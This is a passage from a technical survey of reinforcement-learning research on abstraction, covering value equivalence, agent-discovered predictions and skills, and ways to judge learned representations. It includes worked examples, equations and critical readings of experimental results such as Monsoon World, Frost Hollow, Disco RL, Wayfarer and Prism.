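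A limited model also benefits from ignoring what its planner doesn't need. On small navigation and control tasks, Grimm and colleagues compared models trained for value equivalence with models trained to predict observed transitions. The value-equivalence models led to better policies, especially when the models had little capacity. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), describes the advantage as the freedom to ignore aspects of the environment irrelevant to the task.

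The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, DeepMind's program for board games and Atari games. It learns a hidden state and a model that predicts how that state will change. Its training encourages accurate predictions of values, rewards and good moves, but does not directly push the hidden state to resemble the board or the screen. Grimm and colleagues interpret MuZero as an approximate use of their principle, although they admit to "some abuse of notation" in making the match. They suggest that it may outperform similar systems because its model has to work for many policies and many estimates at once.

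### Readability as an extra term

If two models are equivalent, designers can choose between them on other grounds. Grimm and colleagues mention simplicity, but readability would also be possible. François-Lavet, Precup and colleagues (2019), in *Combined Reinforcement Learning via Abstract Representations*, built an agent called CRAR in which designers can switch this preference on or off. CRAR compresses each image into a few numbers, its abstract state, and learns by reducing a sum of losses:

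$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{value}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{discount}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{transition}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{spread}}$$

The first four terms measure errors in predicting the return, the next reward, the discount and the next abstract state. The last keeps the abstract states of different situations apart and within a fixed range. Without it, the agent could reduce its transition error by giving different situations the same code, which would be easy to predict and useless. None of these terms refers to a human reader. The optional term does so indirectly:

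$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{interpr}} = -\cos\big(\Delta x(s,a),\, v(a)\big)$$

In this formula, $\Delta x(s,a)$ is the change the agent predicts in some chosen features after action $a$, and $v(a)$ is a direction the designer picks for that action. If the designer assigns the direction $(1,0)$ to "move right", a predicted change of $(0.2, 0)$ scores $-1$, the best possible, and a change of $(0, 0.2)$ scores 0.

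François-Lavet and colleagues trained an agent on 5,000 random moves in a small labyrinth, with and without the term. The agent learned a sensible two-dimensional map of the labyrinth in both cases. With the term, a particular action always increased the first feature, so a person could tell what that feature meant.

If we swap the map's two axes, or reverse one of them, and adjust the networks that use the map, the other losses stay the same. This is the renaming argument applied to axes instead of codes, and the extra term here only picks one of several equally good maps. In other cases the term could conflict with accuracy. When a wall blocks the agent, for example, its abstract state shouldn't change, but the term still favours a prediction of movement. The labyrinth had no rewards, so we can't tell from the comparison whether readability reduced the agent's performance. "Interpretable"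 here means only that an action changes a feature in a known direction.

### What a planner with skills can ignore

The theory has recently begun to treat states and skills together. It builds on bisimulation, a stricter condition than having similar action values. Two states are bisimilar if each action brings the same immediate reward in both and the same chance of moving to each group of bisimilar states. In the four-state loop, the odd states form one such group and the even states form another. From either odd state, the agent collects a reward of 1 whatever it does, remains among the odd states if it stays, and moves to an even state if it steps.

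*Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (Huang, Freed and Choset, 2026) replaces actions with skills in this definition. Two situations belong to the same group if the same skills are available in both, and if each skill brings the same expected reward and the same discounted chance of ending in each group. An agent that plans over these groups can do as well as its skills allow, though it might do better with different skills.

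Huang and colleagues also proved that when an agent chains its skills into longer ones, it never needs finer groups and can sometimes use coarser ones. In their example, a driver going to a grocery store has to keep track of the current lane when planning turn by turn. A driver whose skill is "drive to the store" only needs to know roughly where in the city the car is, because choosing lanes is part of the skill.

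They tested this on simulated robots in mazes, with skills lasting 5 to 20 steps, by limiting how much information the abstract state could carry. As they tightened the limit, the agents with the shortest skills failed first. For one robot, an "ant" with eight joints, they also trained separate networks to recover physical quantities from the abstract state, and scored the recovery on a scale where 1 is perfect. In one comparison, the abstract state of an agent with 20-step skills carried 56 bits and scored 0.98 for the ant's position, while that of an agent with 5-step skills carried 121 bits and scored 0.90. With longer skills, the abstract state preserved the ant's position, heading and whether it was upright, but lost much of the detail about its joints.

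People also think in terms of position and heading, and the training objective did not single these out. This suggests that an abstraction can be partly readable simply because the task depends on things that people also care about. But the evidence is limited, because the researchers looked only for seven kinds of quantity they had chosen themselves. A network may also be able to recover position from a code whose individual numbers mean nothing to a person.

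Huang and colleagues prove that their training method yields a bisimulation, but the proof assumes that the networks are flexible enough to match the data exactly and that training finds the best possible solution. In practice, an agent designed around the right condition can still do worse than one that learns better. Theirs succeeded in 60% of trials on average across six benchmark environments, compared with 71.3% for the best of the six other methods they tested.

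### What the theorems leave open

Requiring an agent to use readable abstractions can't raise the best value it could attain. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all abstractions available to it and $\mathcal{R}$ is the subset that people can read, then

$$\max_{\phi \in \mathcal{R}} V^{\phi} \le \max_{\phi \in \mathcal{A}} V^{\phi}$$

because the unrestricted agent could have chosen the best readable abstraction as well. The two sides can be equal, as they are in the loop, where "even" loses nothing.

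But this inequality compares agents that have already found their best abstraction. In his doctoral thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Abel asks for efficient decision making as well as near-optimal behaviour, and Ho and colleagues add that good abstractions guide learning. There are $2^{11{,}999}$ ways to divide the docking robot's 12,000 states into at most two groups. An expert who offers a list of 100 named features reduces the choice to 100. The agent will probably find a good feature much sooner if the list contains one, but more experience won't help if it doesn't. The list would help the agent just as much without the names, but people can usually write such a list only from concepts they already understand.

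Konidaris (2019), in *On the necessity of abstraction*, uses chess to illustrate how much such help can matter. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered the game in about four hours by playing against itself, without specialist knowledge. But people had already given it the board as an eight-by-eight array of pieces, along with the legal moves. A robot with a camera and motors would have to discover both before it could start to learn chess.

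Symbols can also help an agent learn skills. In *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022), a robot is given human-readable symbols such as "hand empty" and "stick grasped" and uses them to learn skills that generalise well from few demonstrations. In *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025), the system first learns its symbols from raw demonstrations and then uses them to learn skills. The advantage may therefore come from having symbols, whether people or the agent chose them. To test this, researchers would have to compare agents that differ only in where their symbols came from.

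The inequality also assumes that the agent works alone. Raman and colleagues consider agents whose users can correct a concept while the agent is running. If the docking robot's camera fails and the robot records "no wall within reach" when it is right beside one, an operator can correct that entry, and the robot may earn more. The operator could not do this for a group known only as "code 7".

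## What happens when the agent chooses its own predictions and skills?

An agent that gets no list of features from an expert has to search for its own. The best-known argument for letting agents do this is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision first built human knowledge into their systems, and that general methods using more computing power later overtook those systems. He concluded that designers should give machines the ability to discover things and leave out what people have already discovered.

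### How the controller's error changes a question

Kearney and colleagues' method gives an agent a fixed number of general value functions (GVFs) and lets it change what they predict while it learns its main task. The agent's controller chooses the actions. It estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action from an input $s$, which combines the current observation with the latest predictions. Each GVF has two sets of weights. The answer weights $\nu$ produce the prediction, and the question weights $\omega$ determine what is predicted by setting the GVF's cumulant and policy.

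In the version in Kearney's thesis, the following happens each time the agent acts:

1. The question weights turn the new observation $o$ into a cumulant, for example $c = \sigma(\omega^\top o)$, where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
2. The GVF adjusts its answer weights to predict this cumulant better.
3. The agent recomputes its previous prediction with the new answer weights, which changes the controller's previous input from $s_t$ to $s'_t$.
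4. The controller computes its error, the gap between what the action now seems to have been worth and what the controller expected from it:

$$\delta = r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(s_{t+1},a) - Q(s'_t,a_t)$$

5. The question weights move in the direction that reduces $\delta^2$:

$$\omega \leftarrow \omega + \alpha\,\delta\,\nabla_\omega Q(s'_t,a_t)$$

The last factor is the meta-gradient. It measures how much the controller's estimate would have changed if the question had been slightly different. In the simplest case, the controller multiplies the prediction by a single weight $w$, and the GVF stores one number per situation and learns with step size $\alpha_\nu$. The chain rule then gives

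$$\nabla_\omega Q = w \cdot \alpha_\nu \cdot c(1-c) \cdot o_{t+1}$$

Suppose the controller's estimate was too low, with $\delta = 0.5$, and that $w = 2$, $c = 0.5$ and both step sizes are 0.1. The question weight for each observed feature that equals 1 rises by $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 2 \times 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.0025$, and the weights for features that equal 0 don't change. The update therefore shifts the agent's question slightly toward the features that were present when a higher prediction would have helped, and no term in it depends on what a person would want to know.

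### Monsoon World

Kearney and colleagues tested this in a small invented world where an agent tends a field. Two steps of drought alternate with two steps of monsoon. The agent earns 1 if it waters during a drought or refrains during a monsoon, and 0 otherwise. It can see whether the crops grew, but not the season. It can't work out what to do next from the last result alone, because half of all successes come just before the season changes.

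An expert would give the agent two questions: how long until watering produces growth, and how long until not watering does. Both can take the form of GVFs whose cumulant is 1 when the crops grow, and whose discount is 0.9 until then and 0 afterwards. The correct answers are easy to work out:

| Phase | "If I keep watering" | "If I never water" |
|---|---|---|
| First step of drought | 1 | 0.81 |
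| Second step of drought | 1 | 0.9 |
| First step of monsoon | 0.81 | 1 |
| Second step of monsoon | 0.9 | 1 |

Each phase of the cycle has a different pair of answers, so an agent that has both can always identify its current phase. The agent uses its previous predictions as inputs to its next ones, which lets it keep track of the phase.

The agent that chose its own two questions solved the problem in 29 of 30 runs, each lasting a million steps. An agent with only its observations did no better than chance. In the one failed run, the predictions lacked the cyclic pattern of the seasons and the agent earned about 0.5 per step, so adding any two predictions was not enough.

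The questions it found were often unlike the expert's. One was about what would happen if the agent almost never watered, which is close to the second expert question. The other was about what would happen if the agent watered about one time in five, which matches neither expert question. Even where the predictions rose and fell much like the expert's, the cumulants and policies behind them could be quite different. An engineer who looked only at the output might name such a prediction "time until the monsoon", which would misdescribe the question.

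Kearney reports that this agent performed about as well as the expert version, but the thesis describes the expert version in two ways. In some places it is an agent that learns the expert's two predictions, as in the 2021 paper. In another it is an "oracle" that receives two inputs capturing the season. If it was an oracle, the result shows that the agent recovered nearly all the hidden information, but not how its questions compare with an expert's. Besides choosing its own questions, this agent explored at random half the time during training, compared with a tenth of the time for the others, and its controller processed its inputs differently.

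### Frost Hollow

The second test world is harder because rewards are rare. The agent walks along a short line with a fire in the middle and a shelter at each end. It gains heat by standing at the fire, and enough heat turns into a reward of 1. Every eight steps a wind blows for two steps, and the agent loses all its heat if it is outside a shelter. The agent can see its position, its heat and whether the wind is blowing, but it has to take shelter before the wind starts.

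Here the controller was a neural network with one additional prediction as input. Kearney trained each agent for 249,000 steps and counted its reward over the next 1,000, in which the best possible total was 50. These are averages over 30 runs, with standard errors:

| Additional prediction | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | 7 ± 2.9 |
| Chosen by an expert | 3.3 ± 1.6 |
| Chosen by the agent | 18.7 ± 4.2 |

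The expert had chosen to predict the wind, but in its successful runs the agent mainly predicted its own heat. According to Kearney, heat leads to reward and also drops when the wind catches the agent in the open, so a single forecast of heat contains information about both reward and wind. People can understand this prediction at once, although the expert had not chosen it, partly because the cumulant was a weighted sum of just nine inputs, each with a known meaning.

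The agent's lead over the expert's prediction is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. The expert's prediction may not have been harmful, though, since it did only about one standard error worse than no prediction. The results also varied greatly between runs. A standard error of 4.2 over 30 runs implies a standard deviation of about 23, so some agents must have done very well while many earned almost nothing.

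*What Should I Know?* (Kearney, Koop and colleagues, 2022) summarises the agents' performance in the two tests as "similar to, or better than" that of agents with expertly chosen predictions. That is true of these agents, but Kearney's thesis also cites an earlier study of Frost Hollow in which many agents with hand-picked predictions earned about 30, and the best, which had a highly specialised representation, earned about 40. Those agents stored their knowledge in tables instead of a neural network. The expert's question therefore worked well for the learner it was designed for, but not for a different one. Experts would have to choose predictions again for every new combination of agent and environment. It also means that 3.3 is a low score to compare against.

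The choice of settings is another reason for caution. Kearney tried many combinations of settings for each agent and kept the one that scored best in the final period, which is also the period the results describe. This tends to inflate scores. The 2021 paper adds that the method is sensitive to the step sizes of the question weights. People also still decided how many predictions the agent would have and, in Frost Hollow, how far ahead those predictions would extend.

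### Questions that only shape the network

Researchers had already let agents choose questions in much larger environments. In *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks*, Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues (2019) described their work as part of a trend towards relying on data rather than human design. In their system, a separate network generates the questions by computing cumulants (and, for Atari games, discounts) from observations a few steps later. The agent learns the predictions as auxiliary tasks, which changes the internal features of a network that the controller also uses. The controller does not receive the predictions themselves as input.

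A question of this kind affects the agent's behaviour only after many updates, so a gradient that looks one update ahead may miss its value. Veeriah and colleagues therefore let the agent make $L$ updates to its weights $\theta$, and then adjusted the question weights $\eta$ according to the main-task loss along the way:

$$\eta \leftarrow \eta - \alpha \nabla_\eta \sum_{k=1}^{L} \mathcal{L}^{\text{RL}}(\theta_k)$$

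In a four-room grid where the agent had to collect two objects in order, looking one or two updates ahead produced nothing useful. Performance was best at 25 updates and worse at 50, perhaps because the longer gradients were noisier. One update was enough for Kearney's agents, probably because their controller used each prediction directly.

In the strictest test, the shared features were trained only on the auxiliary questions, not on the main task. With questions it had discovered itself, the agent still found optimal policies in two small grid-like worlds. In three Atari games it reached about the same level as IMPALA, then a leading agent, although it learned more slowly. With questions designed by people, such as predicting the next reward or controlling changes in the pixels, the Atari agents learned almost nothing.

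The advantage was smaller when the main task also trained the features. Veeriah and colleagues chose the ten games out of 57 where the human-designed pixel task had helped most. Adding discovered questions to IMPALA brought large gains in six, small gains in two and losses in two. No set of auxiliary questions, discovered or designed, beat plain IMPALA in every game.

### Predictions with no meaning fixed in advance

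Even if the agent fills in the details of a GVF, people have already decided that it must predict a discounted sum of some signal. A method published in *Nature* in 2025 drops this requirement. Each agent outputs a policy and some additional predictions whose meaning nobody specifies (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *disco rl*, their page about the work). A second network, the meta-network, takes the agent's outputs and rewards as input and computes how to update both the policy and the predictions. It replaces the learning algorithm, which people normally write as equations. An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, presented a learned rule that included both what to predict and how to learn from the predictions.

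The meta-network starts out random, so at first the agents learn nothing from it. Oh and colleagues used it to train a large population of agents, each in its own environment. They measured how well the agents performed and used a meta-gradient to improve the meta-network. They then froze the meta-network and used it to train new agents from scratch. The predictions get their meaning only through this process, because a prediction is about whatever the meta-network trains it to track.

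*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that Disco57, a rule discovered on 57 Atari games, reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on those games. That is the average of the middle half of the scores, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. No earlier rule designed by people had scored as high. Disco57 also worked on games that weren't used to discover it, including the ProcGen collection, Crafter and NetHack, and a version discovered on 103 environments was stronger still.

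Oh and colleagues then found that the predictions identified important events a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and changes in how random the agent's choice of actions would be (its policy's entropy). People can understand both descriptions, but they cover only what the predictions tend to respond to, whereas a GVF's definition specifies exactly what the prediction should equal.

The additional predictions appear to improve performance, at least on harder tasks. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) compares Disco with a "no-auxiliary" variant in Catch, a simple game on a grid. On an 8×8 grid, their final normalised scores were within 0.02 of each other. On a 16×16 grid, the variant's final score was between 0.43 and 0.76 lower, depending on whether the game's rules changed partway through.

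It is less clear how general the discovered rule is. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) tested the released version, Disco103, on six small tasks against DQN, a standard algorithm designed by people. The agents had small networks, 600 additional prediction outputs, and only four million steps to learn. Disco103 did better on two Atari games, scoring 874 against 409 on Q\*bert and 441 against 389 on Seaquest. It did worse on the other four tasks, including landing a simulated spacecraft, where it scored 94 against DQN's 188. The rule was discovered using larger agents that learned from images for much longer, so the test provides little evidence about the original Atari result. It does show that a rule that took 2,048 specialised processor cores 60 hours to discover can lose to a simple one outside its usual setting.

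Gaspard's main experiment removed another human contribution, the design of the games. People designed the Atari games for other people to enjoy, so a rule discovered on them might depend on structure that people like. He instead discovered a rule on 16 games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. Agents using this rule did better than agents using the untrained rule on all 26 games he tested, including the six designed by people, but they did worse than DQN on most of them.

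### Why discovered skills collapse

Predictions can also help an agent reuse skills. A skill that depends on predicted outcomes may still apply in a new maze, where a skill that depends on the old maze's coordinates would be useless. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) found in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* that prediction-based skills learned from demonstrations considerably sped up learning on new tasks.

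Discovering skills from reward alone is more difficult, because the skills tend to collapse. One form of collapse is that every skill shrinks to a single action. Suppose an agent is running option $o$ and arrives in state $s'$. It can continue, or it can stop and pick the best option available. If it stops with probability $\beta$, its expected return is

$$U = (1-\beta)\,Q(s',o) + \beta \max_{o'} Q(s',o')$$

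The maximum can't be smaller than $Q(s',o)$, so raising $\beta$ never reduces $U$. If continuing is worth 0.80 and the best alternative is worth 0.81, a method that adjusts $\beta$ to increase reward will push $\beta$ towards 1. Noise in the estimates constantly produces small differences like this one, and an agent that always stops after one step has no skills in any useful sense. One remedy is to penalize switching. With a penalty of 0.02, the agent would continue.

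In the other form of collapse, the skills become copies of one another, or one skill takes over the whole task. A single policy can already choose the best action in every state, so a second skill can't increase the best possible return. If all the skills learn from the same reward, nothing in that reward keeps them different. Skills are valuable because they help the agent explore, learn faster and handle new tasks, but the return on one finished task doesn't measure these benefits.

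### Skills from the shape of the environment

Researchers can prevent collapse by giving each skill its own reward, but if people choose those rewards, they are still specifying the skills. Lintunen and Machado (2026) object in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* that a designer who supplies the subgoals assumes what the agent should have discovered, and that the method is then only as general as those subgoals. Their agent, Wayfarer, derives its rewards from the structure of the environment.

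Wayfarer learns features that change as slowly as possible from one observation to the next while remaining distinct from each other. In a building with two rooms and a narrow doorway, one such feature might be about −1 everywhere in the left room and +1 everywhere in the right, because an agent that wanders about seldom changes rooms. For each feature $u$, Wayfarer learns one skill that earns the change in the feature over a few steps,

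$$r = u(x_{t+n}) - u(x_t)$$

and another that earns the opposite. In the building, walking around one room earns the first skill almost nothing, but going through the doorway to the right earns it about 2. The second skill learns to go back. Two skills with opposite rewards can't easily become copies. They can't learn to stop after one step either, because the designers fixed the probability of stopping.

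A slowly changing feature can also be useless. A countdown timer changes slowly whatever the agent does, so a skill rewarded for it would learn nothing. Wayfarer therefore trains its features on a representation from which it can infer which actions it took, and this favours things it controls.

Lintunen and Machado report that their agent, Wayfarer, achieved the best results so far on ten especially hard Atari games among agents that learn from a single stream of experience, without parallel copies of the game. The largest gains came in games that require long exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to collect keys and avoid enemies across many rooms. Earlier methods often depended on hand-made or nearly symbolic representations, so the results are evidence that agents can do without them. The results are weaker evidence that discovered skills are better than an expert's,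 because Wayfarer was compared with other complete agents, which differ from it in more than the origin of their skills.

The skills would also be hard to label. Wayfarer's features keep changing as it explores, and its skills change with them, so a behaviour that once earned reward may no longer be available through the same option. The agent also seems to use its skills mostly at the edge of what it knows, and to return to single actions once a region is familiar. That return is a sign of success here, because by then the agent has learned from the experience its skills produced.

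### Subgoals that depend on a few features

An agent can also set itself subgoals by trying to repeat something new. If it saves each whole situation and learns to get back to it, it ends up with far too many skills. For example, if a robot grasps a cup on a table with five other objects, and each of those can be in any of ten places, there are 100,000 situations in which it has grasped the cup. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris, 2026) proposes that the agent work out which part of the situation was new and ignore the rest.

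The agent estimates how novel each situation is, and the estimate falls as it sees similar situations more often. When novelty rises sharply, the agent compares the new situation with less novel ones from shortly before or after. In the simpler version, it replaces one feature at a time with its value from a less novel moment and checks whether the novelty drops. If replacing the key removes most of the novelty but replacing the wall colour doesn't, the subgoal will depend on the key alone. For Montezuma's Revenge, the agent estimates how much each part of the image contributes to the novelty.

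Bagaria and colleagues compared this agent with three others. One used the same procedure, but its subgoals required matching every pixel. The other two had no skills, and one of them sought novelty. Over five runs each, the agent with selective subgoals had the best final performance in all three test environments. The pixel-matching agent beat the novelty-seeking agent in a grid world with a locked door, but did worse in a taxi task and in Montezuma's Revenge. So skills helped consistently only when their subgoals ignored irrelevant detail.

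Some of the subgoals are easy to describe, such as having the sword near the skulls. Another is reached whenever the player appears in a certain part of the screen, in any room. One combines picking up a key with having exactly one life left, which is clear enough, but an expert probably wouldn't ask for it. Others follow moving enemies that the agent can't control, and Bagaria and colleagues count these among the useless ones.

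People still had some influence on which subgoals were possible, because the agent could choose only from the parts of the image that existing computer-vision tools had picked out. It did not learn to divide the image itself. The tools included a pretrained model that separates a picture into segments, and Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that these tools are biased towards objects. None of the agents used for comparison had subgoals written by an expert, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person would have chosen better ones.

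## How can an abstraction be judged if nobody has named it?

An agent that invents its own predictions and skills will invent some bad ones, and something has to separate them from the good ones. Richard Sutton wanted the agent to do this itself. In *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), he proposed the principle that an AI system can build up and keep only the knowledge it can check for itself. If people have to find and fix the errors, he argued, the system will stay "limited in size to what people can monitor and understand". On this view, requiring people to understand every abstraction limits what an agent can know.

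Sutton's examples came from games. The chess computer Deep Blue checked its moves by searching the positions they could lead to, but it scored those positions with a formula that people had tuned and that it never tested. TD-Gammon, a champion backgammon program, tested and improved its own scoring.

In a note dated one day earlier, Sutton (2001) explained what checking would involve for a robot. If a typical robot's vision system at the time identified a doorway and the robot then failed to get through, it could not connect the failure to the identification, so it would repeat the mistake until a person corrected it. But a robot with a routine for sitting down and a way to measure whether it succeeded can improve its own detector of things to sit on, without being told which objects people call chairs. Sutton accepted that such an agent's representations might differ from everyone else's.

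### Prediction error as the test

Somebody still has to write the sitting routine and decide what counts as success. General value functions (GVFs) seemed to remove this step, because the cumulant, policy and discount determine the correct value of every prediction, even one that nobody has named. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) calls a prediction accurate to the extent that its values match the true value function, and proposes extending this idea to all knowledge of the world. It acknowledges that an agent can rarely measure this match exactly.

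White, Modayil and Sutton (2012), in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, measured the accuracy of predictions made by a robot with 53 sensors as it drove around a two-metre pen. The robot learned 795 predictions, one for each combination of a sensor, one of five constant actions and one of three discounts. About every five seconds, it interrupted its usual behaviour, repeated a single action for five seconds, and compared its sensor readings with its predictions. These tests took up half of a 7.3-hour run, and every additional way of behaving would have needed its own tests. The researchers therefore switched to an error estimate that the robot could compute while it learned, and the robot went on to learn value functions for a thousand ways of behaving.

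The new estimate measures something different. Let $\phi$ be the list of features that a prediction uses, and $\delta$ the gap between its current estimate and what the agent senses next, plus its discounted next estimate. The quantity is

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta\phi]^\top\;\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]^{-1}\;\mathbb{E}[\delta\phi]$$

This measure covers only the error that the agent could still remove by reweighting its existing features, so an agent with poor features can reach zero while still predicting poorly. In the extreme case, the only feature is a constant 1, and the formula reduces to $(\mathbb{E}[\delta])^2$. If the docking robot's finger would meet a wall on 20% of steps, a constant prediction of 0.2 is 0.8 too low on those steps and 0.2 too high on the rest. These errors cancel, so the measure is 0 even though the prediction never distinguishes a wall from open floor. White and colleagues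 noted that the old test gave some indication of how good the features were, while the new measure would normally fall to zero.

### Touch in Minecraft

*What's a good prediction?*, by Kearney and colleagues, gives an example where this matters. The agent moves around a 30-by-30-block pen in Minecraft. It senses whether it is touching something and sees 100 pixels picked at random from its camera image. It learns Ring's Touch prediction and two predictions built on it, touch-left and touch-right.

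The researchers trained two versions with identical definitions. In one, Touch could use detailed features of the agent's observations, and in the other it had a single constant feature. The constant-feature Touch has no information about the walls, but its one weight moves towards each new touch reading, so its output tracks the current reading. Touch-left and touch-right had adequate features in both versions and differed only in which Touch they learned from.

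Over 250,000 steps, averaged over 30 trials, the echo accumulated less error than the real prediction, as measured by RUPEE, a running estimate based on the formula above. The echo's flaw appeared in the predictions built on it. When the agent walked up to a wall and turned left, which put the wall on its right, the touch-left prediction built on the echo rose as if there were a wall on the left. The matching touch-right prediction rose before the agent had turned. The predictions built on the real Touch followed the wall's position much better, yet their RUPEE was only slightly lower. A designer who looked only at errors would have chosen the echo and seen little sign of the harm to the predictions built on it.

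Kearney and Pilarski had already found the same fault in data from a robotic arm that a person was controlling. They compared two predictions of the elbow's angle over about 2.5 seconds. The prediction that rose before the elbow moved had a higher error than the one that just followed the current angle.

An echo can have a lower error than a more useful predictor. Suppose the robot's finger would meet nothing for ten steps, then a wall for ten steps, in a repeating cycle. The echo is wrong by 1 twice in each cycle of twenty steps, so its mean squared error is 0.1. A cautious predictor that gives 0.35 before every step without contact and 0.65 before every step with it has a mean squared error of 0.1225. Yet a robot that stops whenever the prediction exceeds 0.5 would stop in time with the cautious predictor and hit every wall with the echo.

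The Minecraft experiment shows that a low-error prediction can ruin other predictions. The agent had no reward to earn, so the experiment doesn't measure how much such a prediction would reduce an agent's performance.

### Signs inside the learning process

Kearney and colleagues propose to judge a prediction by how the agent is learning it. Each weight $w_i$ gets its own step size $\alpha_i$, which controls how far the weight moves at each update, and the agent adjusts the step sizes as it goes. In the simplest version,

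$$\beta_i \leftarrow \beta_i + \theta\,\delta\,\phi_i\,\omega_i, \qquad \alpha_i = e^{\beta_i}$$

where $\omega_i$ is a running record of recent changes to the weight and $\theta$ is a small constant. If the weight keeps moving in the same direction, bigger steps would have been more efficient, so the step size grows. If the updates keep reversing, it shrinks. With $\theta = 0.1$, $\delta\phi_i = 0.5$ and $\omega_i = 0.2$, for example, the step size grows by about 1%.

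The step sizes alone separated the good versions of touch-left and touch-right from the bad ones. They shrank as the agent learned the good versions, but stayed at about 0.25 for the ones built on the echo. They did not separate the real Touch from the echo, because the echo's step size also settled down, so the researchers had to combine step sizes with weights in the score $|w|/\alpha$. This score is high when a feature has a large weight that has stopped changing. The real Touch scored higher than the echo, and the good versions of touch-left and touch-right scored higher than the bad ones.

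This score may not expose useless predictors in every environment. The echo's only feature always equals 1, so its weight is its current output, which is low because the agent rarely touches walls. In a narrow corridor, where a wall is nearly always within reach, the same useless predictor would have a weight near 1 and might score well. A high score also means only that the features suit the question. A prediction of one pixel's brightness could score highly without being useful to the agent.

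People can learn something from step sizes without knowing what the features stand for. Kearney describes tests in which she and her collaborators used data from a prosthetic arm with 108 sensors and simulated faults in four elbow sensors. When those sensors produced only noise, the average step size for predicting them fell from 0.00065 to 0.00037. When they were stuck at a nearly constant value, the largest step sizes doubled, from 0.0025 to 0.005. An engineer could notice either fault. But the step sizes moved in opposite directions even though the sensors gave the agent no information about the elbow in either case, so a large step size doesn't necessarily mean that a feature is relevant.

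### What the designers already knew

Kearney and colleagues knew which predictor was useless before they ran the experiment. They chose the constant feature because it obviously couldn't support a prediction about walls, and they knew what "touch" was supposed to indicate to the agent. The pen was also simple enough that they could work out the right answer at every step and plot it beside the predictions. Kearney concedes in her thesis that this kind of inspection relies on designers, is hard to automate, and is impossible in many environments of interest.

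Without the name, it isn't clear that the echo is faulty. An agent that needs to remember briefly that it has just brushed against something would do better with the echo than with the forecast. By naming the prediction, the expert decided which of these jobs it was for.

An abstraction can be judged by its usefulness instead of by a label. An abstraction such as touch is good if it helps the agent learn another, such as touch-left, which is good if it helps with something else. For an agent with a task, this chain ends at the reward, the one standard that doesn't depend on what any particular abstraction means. Kearney's agents used that standard to choose their questions in Monsoon World and Frost Hollow.

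### Tests that need no name

The most direct test is to train the agent with and without an abstraction and compare the rewards. The comparison includes any help the abstraction gives during learning, but it takes a lot of compute because each abstraction needs its own training runs, and results can vary a lot from run to run.

Removing an abstraction from a finished agent, which researchers call ablation, takes much less computation, but it can miss the importance of abstractions that duplicate each other. If two of the docking robot's predictions both indicate a nearby wall, the robot may manage with only one of them. An engineer who removes them one at a time will then conclude that neither matters, even though removing both could leave the robot unable to find the dock. Ablation also can't show that a skill was essential for early exploration if the agent has since stopped using it.

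An engineer can also swap one code for another and watch what the agent does. If the engineer replaces the current code with "code 7" while the robot is on open floor, and the robot starts moving as if it were following a wall, then code 7 affects wall-following. The engineer can learn this before knowing which situations produce code 7.

*Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) applied ablation and swapping to agents that play Go on a 7×7 board. A trained network turns each position into 128 numbers, and a standard clustering method uses these numbers to sort positions into 64 groups, with no human labels. A new policy then learns to choose moves from the group's code alone. For the strongest agent, this policy won 99.1% of games against the Go program GnuGo, about the same as the original network's 98.5%.

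Pravetz took 500 positions and replaced the code in each with five others in turn. The chosen move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 cases, which he presents as evidence that the codes cause the agent's decisions. They do, but he had designed the policy to take the code as its only input, so the figure measures how often two codes lead to different moves. Swapping codes would reveal more about an agent that also had other inputs.

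For ablation, he made the agent play a random legal move whenever a given code came up. Before ablation it won every game. These four codes had the largest effects:

| Code | Share of positions | Games won after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| C16 | 15.4% | 51.8% |
| C47 | 33.0% | 90.6% |
| C29 | 6.3% | 90.6% |
| C6 | 4.6% | 92.8% |

The most common code was therefore far from the most important. But the drop for C16 shows only that playing at random in those positions badly hurts the agent's results, not that the agent gains much by distinguishing them from other positions. Merging C16 with the most similar code and letting the agent play on could test that. Pravetz also describes 51.8% as near the level of random play, although his random player won only 3.5% of its games.

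Pravetz's most useful result shows that reward is a poor test of an abstraction when the task can be done without it. To transfer a policy from one agent to another, he had to match their codes, and one matching method assigned all 64 of the first agent's codes to a single code of the second. The policy then made the same choice whatever was on the board, yet it won 97.2% of its games, compared with 68.8% for the matching method he recommends. Another agent, trained to imitate GnuGo, put every position it met into one group and still won 98%. GnuGo on this small board evidently has a weakness that a player can exploit without looking at the position, so a high win rate against it is no evidence that the codes capture anything about Go.

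The same test clearly showed that the codes failed on the Atari game Breakout, without anyone having to name them. The original agent earned 15.1 points per life, while the policy that saw only codes earned 0.3, the same as random play. Pravetz does use human concepts to explain the failure, though, saying that each code came from a still image, which left out the ball's speed and direction.

The codes also depend on chance. When Pravetz repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the groups overlapped only partly (an agreement of 0.21, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance). The finding that C16 is important therefore applies to one fitted model, and an engineer who refits the groups would have to look for C16's counterpart.

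### Is an accurate prediction knowledge?

Kearney and Pilarski's *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* considers the same problem through epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge. On a traditional account, knowledge is belief that is true and justified. Kearney and Pilarski set belief aside and follow Sutton and colleagues in treating accuracy as truth. That leaves the question of what would justify a prediction.

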